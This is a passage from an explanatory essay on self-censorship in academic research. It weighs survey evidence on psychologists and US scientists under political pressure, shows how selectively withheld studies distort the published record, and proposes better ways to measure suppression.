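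Average reluctance ranged from 26 to 50, depending on the claim. For nine of the ten claims, professors who were more confident that the claim was true were also more reluctant to speak, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.50. For the claim that academia discriminates against Black people, professors who doubted it were more reluctant. The profession leans heavily to the left, so reluctance was greatest among people whose views were least welcome. What psychologists say at conferences would therefore make the profession seem more united than it is.

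Tenured and untenured professors both averaged about 40 on the reluctance scale. This may be because they most feared ostracism, insulting labels and attacks on social media, which tenure doesn't protect against. Most professors opposed suppressing research on moral grounds, and *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* reports widespread contempt for colleagues who petition for retractions on those grounds. Professors may therefore expect more hostility than they would meet, though a few determined critics can still damage a reputation.

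The survey measured reluctance to voice an opinion, which is different from withholding a result. For example, a memory researcher who keeps quiet about the causes of crime isn't withholding any data.

### Who replies, and why people stay silent

Only about 10 per cent of the invited psychologists replied. They closely resembled the whole group in age, sex, rank and politics, but they may still have differed in how much they self-censor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 out of 1,000 professors self-censor. If 20 per cent of those 200 reply but only 5 per cent of the others do, the survey will show a rate of 50 per cent. If the response rates are reversed, it will show a rate of 6 per cent. Either could happen, since people with a grievance may be keen to reply, while frightened people may not trust a promise of anonymity.

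Who runs a survey also matters, because an advocacy group has a reason to publicise the most alarming figure, even if its survey is sound. Clark and colleagues note that nonprofit organisations, rather than academics writing for peer-reviewed journals, have often done this research. Their own count of 486 scholars targeted for their teaching or research comes from FIRE, which campaigns for free speech, and three of Clark's co-authors worked there.

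These figures also don't separate scholars who stay silent out of fear from those who stay silent because they judge that a finding would hurt people. In Undark's *The Threat of Self-Censorship in Science* (2023), Clark said that silence out of concern for others could be laudable, but that nobody knows whether scholars' fears of harm are accurate.

One survey of political scientists did ask about reasons for self-censorship. Rowsell reported in Times Higher Education that 64 per cent were concerned about harassment, 48 per cent about professional consequences such as losing a job or promotion, and 26 per cent about legal sanctions. These are fears of harm to themselves, so this group seems mostly to have been giving way to pressure. But the survey asked about freedom to discuss subjects such as Israel and Palestine, and academics may have different reasons for withholding research.

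### A criticism and the reply

In *Censorship or inclusion?*, two researchers in New Zealand, Darlow and Gray (2024), criticised the 2023 paper by Clark and colleagues. According to *Reply to Darlow and Gray* (Clark, al-Gharbi and colleagues, 2024), they accused Clark and colleagues of suggesting that censorship increases as more women and people from diverse backgrounds enter academia. Darlow and Gray argued that censorship is needed to prevent harm, but would become unnecessary if vulnerable groups took part in research on their own communities. They also objected to a New Zealand survey in the paper, in which 26 per cent of academics said they were not free to do the research of their choice. Its response rate was so low that Gray had filed an official complaint about its credibility.

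Clark and colleagues conceded that the survey might overstate or understate the true rate. They denied making any claim about people from diverse backgrounds, and said that explaining why women support censorship more than men do is not blaming women. They thought it impractical to require members of a community to help run every study of it, and doubted that this would end censorship. They gave the example of the economist Roland Fryer, a Black scholar from an impoverished community, whose colleagues told him, "Don't publish this. You'll ruin your career," after he found no racial differences in police shootings.

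Fryer's case shows that researchers who belong to the group they study can still face pressure. But it is one case, and he published anyway, so it hardly tests whether involving communities would reduce harm or censorship. Clark and colleagues admit that nobody has data on the harms and benefits of censorship or its alternatives.

Members of disadvantaged groups also report being censored. *Racism and censorship in the editorial and peer review process* describes a paper in which Black psychologists criticised a professional organisation. Two of the journal's associate editors and its publisher, rather than independent experts, reviewed the paper. They rejected it and would consider a new version only if it left out Black members' first-hand accounts. The editor reportedly said such accounts did not belong in a scientific journal and asked how anyone could check them. That could be a sincere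 objection to the method, but it would be less convincing if the journal would have accepted equally unchecked accounts that praised the organisation. Only the authors' side of the story is available.

### How selective silence distorts the record

Self-censorship does the most damage when it removes results from one side of a question. Suppose 20 equally sound studies have tested a claim, and 8 support it while 12 oppose it. If researchers withhold two thirds of the opposing studies, readers see 8 studies for the claim and 4 against, and reasonably conclude that it is true. The published studies together mislead readers even though each one is honest. Clark and colleagues illustrate the same danger with a diagram.

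| Share of opposing studies withheld | Published studies for and against | Share of published studies that support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 and 12 | 40% |
| A quarter | 8 and 9 | 47% |
| A third | 8 and 8 | 50% |
| Two thirds | 8 and 4 | 67% |

Withholding even a quarter of the opposing studies makes the question look almost evenly balanced. A government that relied on the last row might spend years on a programme that doesn't work. Readers could correct for the missing studies if they knew how many there were, but surveys count the people who self-censor, not the studies they withhold.

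If researchers withheld half the results on each side, readers would see 4 studies for the claim and 6 against. They would have less evidence, but it would still favor the right conclusion. Avoiding a topic before anyone knows the results can also leave the balance of evidence unchanged, unless the researchers most likely to find an unwelcome result are also the most likely to stay away. The survey of psychologists gives some reason to fear that they are. Publishing a dangerous finding without the details needed to repeat the study largely avoids this distortion, because readers still learn the conclusion.

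Clark and colleagues also worry that censorship will make the public trust scientists less, so that people ignore their advice in a pandemic. They cite a finding that *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden reduced trust in both the journal and scientists generally. This shows that open partisanship can reduce trust, but suppressing a study can't anger people who don't know about it. Trust is more likely to fall when people discover the suppression, or when a scientist complains about it online.

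Clark and colleagues fear that if researchers avoid a sensitive subject, they will leave it to extremists. Talisse and Aikin, in their reply to Kitcher, also worry about leaving such subjects to the wrong people. Fringe researchers did write the papers on race that used American children's data, but they would probably have done so even if others had not held back.

### Pressure from government since 2025

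In 2023 Clark and colleagues wrote that governments in liberal democracies rarely censor science. But since January 2025 the Trump administration has cancelled thousands of research grants, many of them on gender, diversity or vaccination. By late 2025, 21 US states also had laws or policies limiting how universities teach subjects such as race and gender.

From September to November 2025, Ithaka S+R, a nonprofit research organisation, surveyed academic researchers about the effects of state and federal policies. *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers* (Ruediger, McCracken and Barefield, 2026) analysed 4,003 responses. Asked to tick every statement that applied to them, 20 per cent of participants said they had avoided certain research topics in the past five years because of changes in state law or policy. In states with restrictions, the figure was 29 per cent.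 Eight per cent of all participants had had a federal grant cancelled in 2025.

The question is better worded than those in many earlier surveys because it covers something people have done and specifies the cause. The survey also covered ordinary matters such as collaboration and research support, so it probably attracted fewer people with a grievance than a survey about censorship would. But Ithaka emailed more than 225,000 addresses, and the response rate was 2.98 per cent. With 4,003 answers, random sampling error is only about one percentage point, but that figure doesn't account for the people who didn't reply.

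Comparisons within the survey are more informative than the totals. Compared with the social sciences, the odds of having avoided a topic were about twice as high in education and nursing, and a little over a third as high in mathematics. This is roughly what one would expect if the laws caused the avoidance, since they rarely affect anything a mathematician studies. The survey also found that the laws had affected the research of 66 per cent of respondents at public universities in the restricted states, but this figure is less useful because it combines people who avoided topics with people who only felt that the law limited them or who applied for jobs elsewhere.

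Arizona State University's SciOPS panel surveyed 280 scientists at 131 universities about federal policy. *US Researchers Say Trump's Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship* (Techdirt, 2026), written by two of the researchers, reports that more than a third had abandoned plans for at least one research topic since January 2025 because they feared consequences for their work or careers. Almost half had reframed a topic, and 43 per cent had warned students or collaborators to be careful about what they said in public. SciOPS reports that 55 per cent had edited keywords in research proposals. It calls the survey nationally representative, but neither SciOPS nor the article gives a response rate. Even if everyone invited had replied, a sample of 280 would have a margin of error of about six percentage points.

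In June 2026 almost 1,000 ecologists, evolutionary biologists and marine scientists answered another survey. Tens of thousands had been invited. The American Society of Naturalists' *A technical report on the impacts of federal policies* (2026) says they described chilled speech and censorship of scientific terms. Because so few replied, the survey adds examples of these problems but not a reliable estimate of how common they are.

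#### The October 2026 report on public health

The campaign group #DefendResearch and the firm Research Consulting studied political pressure in public health by collecting incidents, and published their report in October 2026. They registered their method in advance and drew more than 4,200 extracts from 244 scholarly and news sources. Meadows (2026), a member of the campaign's team, says in *From Anecdote to Evidence* that the sources date from January 2025 to June 2026, and that AI did the analysis with human review.

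According to Defend Research's *From anecdote to evidence* (2026), the government disrupted more than 5,700 NIH grants worth $14.7 billion and dropped questions about gender identity and sexual orientation from roughly 360 federal data collections. Scientists at the Department of Veterans Affairs needed clearance from political appointees before publishing or speaking publicly. When the government reversed such actions, it fully restored what had been lost only about a third of the time.

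Outsiders can check a cancelled grant or a deleted question against public records, which makes these findings firmer than most survey answers. But the report can't show what share of researchers the pressure affected, because it includes only incidents that someone wrote about. The report also had a political purpose, and Meadows describes it as arriving "just in time for the US midterm elections".

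The report treats a decline in diversity-related language as evidence of self-censorship. That is plausible, since many scientists say they edited their proposals, but the same number of projects might be continuing under different names. Meadows herself calls self-censorship especially hard to track.

### What different censors have in common

Left-leaning colleagues are the most likely source of the pressure psychologists reported, while conservative politicians were behind the 2003 dispute and the recent federal policies. In both settings, people changed their behaviour without being punished. Tenured psychologists kept quiet even though they could not easily be fired, and scientists dropped topics after 2003 even though nobody had lost a grant. A censor may therefore need only a few public examples, and counting dismissals or cancelled grants will miss much of the effect.

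Under political pressure, scientists were also more likely to change their words than their topics. About half of Kempner's sample removed words from applications, and a quarter dropped topics. In the SciOPS sample two decades later, 55 per cent removed words and more than a third dropped topics. The samples are too different to show that the problem has grown, but in both periods many scientists apparently disguised their work to try to save it.

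Suppressing studies misleads readers in the same way whether the studies embarrass a government or offend professors. A person who objects to only one kind of suppression therefore needs another argument, for example that one kind of finding does more harm.

### Better ways to measure it

Clark and colleagues want journals to put reviews and decision letters online, with names removed where necessary, so that researchers can look for double standards. Reviews of rejected papers would be the most useful, but the only journal they knew of that shared them was *Meta-Psychology*. They suggest letting authors choose whether to release the reviews. That would protect authors from embarrassment, but those who felt mistreated would be the most likely to agree, which would make journals look worse than they are. Clark and colleagues also propose that conferences make release a condition of submission,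 which could avoid this problem.

The audits that Clark and colleagues propose, in which journals receive papers with identical methods but different results, would give stronger evidence. Suppose researchers send each version to a different set of 100 journals, and 30 journals send the first version out for review but only 12 send out the second. The quality of the methods could not explain that gap, and chance would rarely produce it. Audits take editors' and reviewers' time, so journals would have to agree in advance. Clark and colleagues point out that journals often publish similar audits of other institutions.

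They also propose that journals record every serious demand for a retraction, the reasons for it and the outcome. Researchers could then check whether papers with the same flaw are treated differently depending on their conclusions. With such a record, they could have compared the retracted paper on female mentors with other papers that used co-authorship as a stand-in for mentoring.

None of these reforms would detect studies that scientists never submitted. To find those, researchers could start with projects that left an earlier trace, such as a grant or an ethics approval, and ask the scientists why no paper followed. They could also ask whether the scientists would resume the work if the threat to their careers disappeared, which would help show whether they had stopped out of fear or judgement. This would still miss topics that scientists abandoned before applying for a grant or approval.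 The best available way to study those may be to ask the same scientists the same specific questions every year and see whether their answers change after a new law or a public campaign against a colleague.
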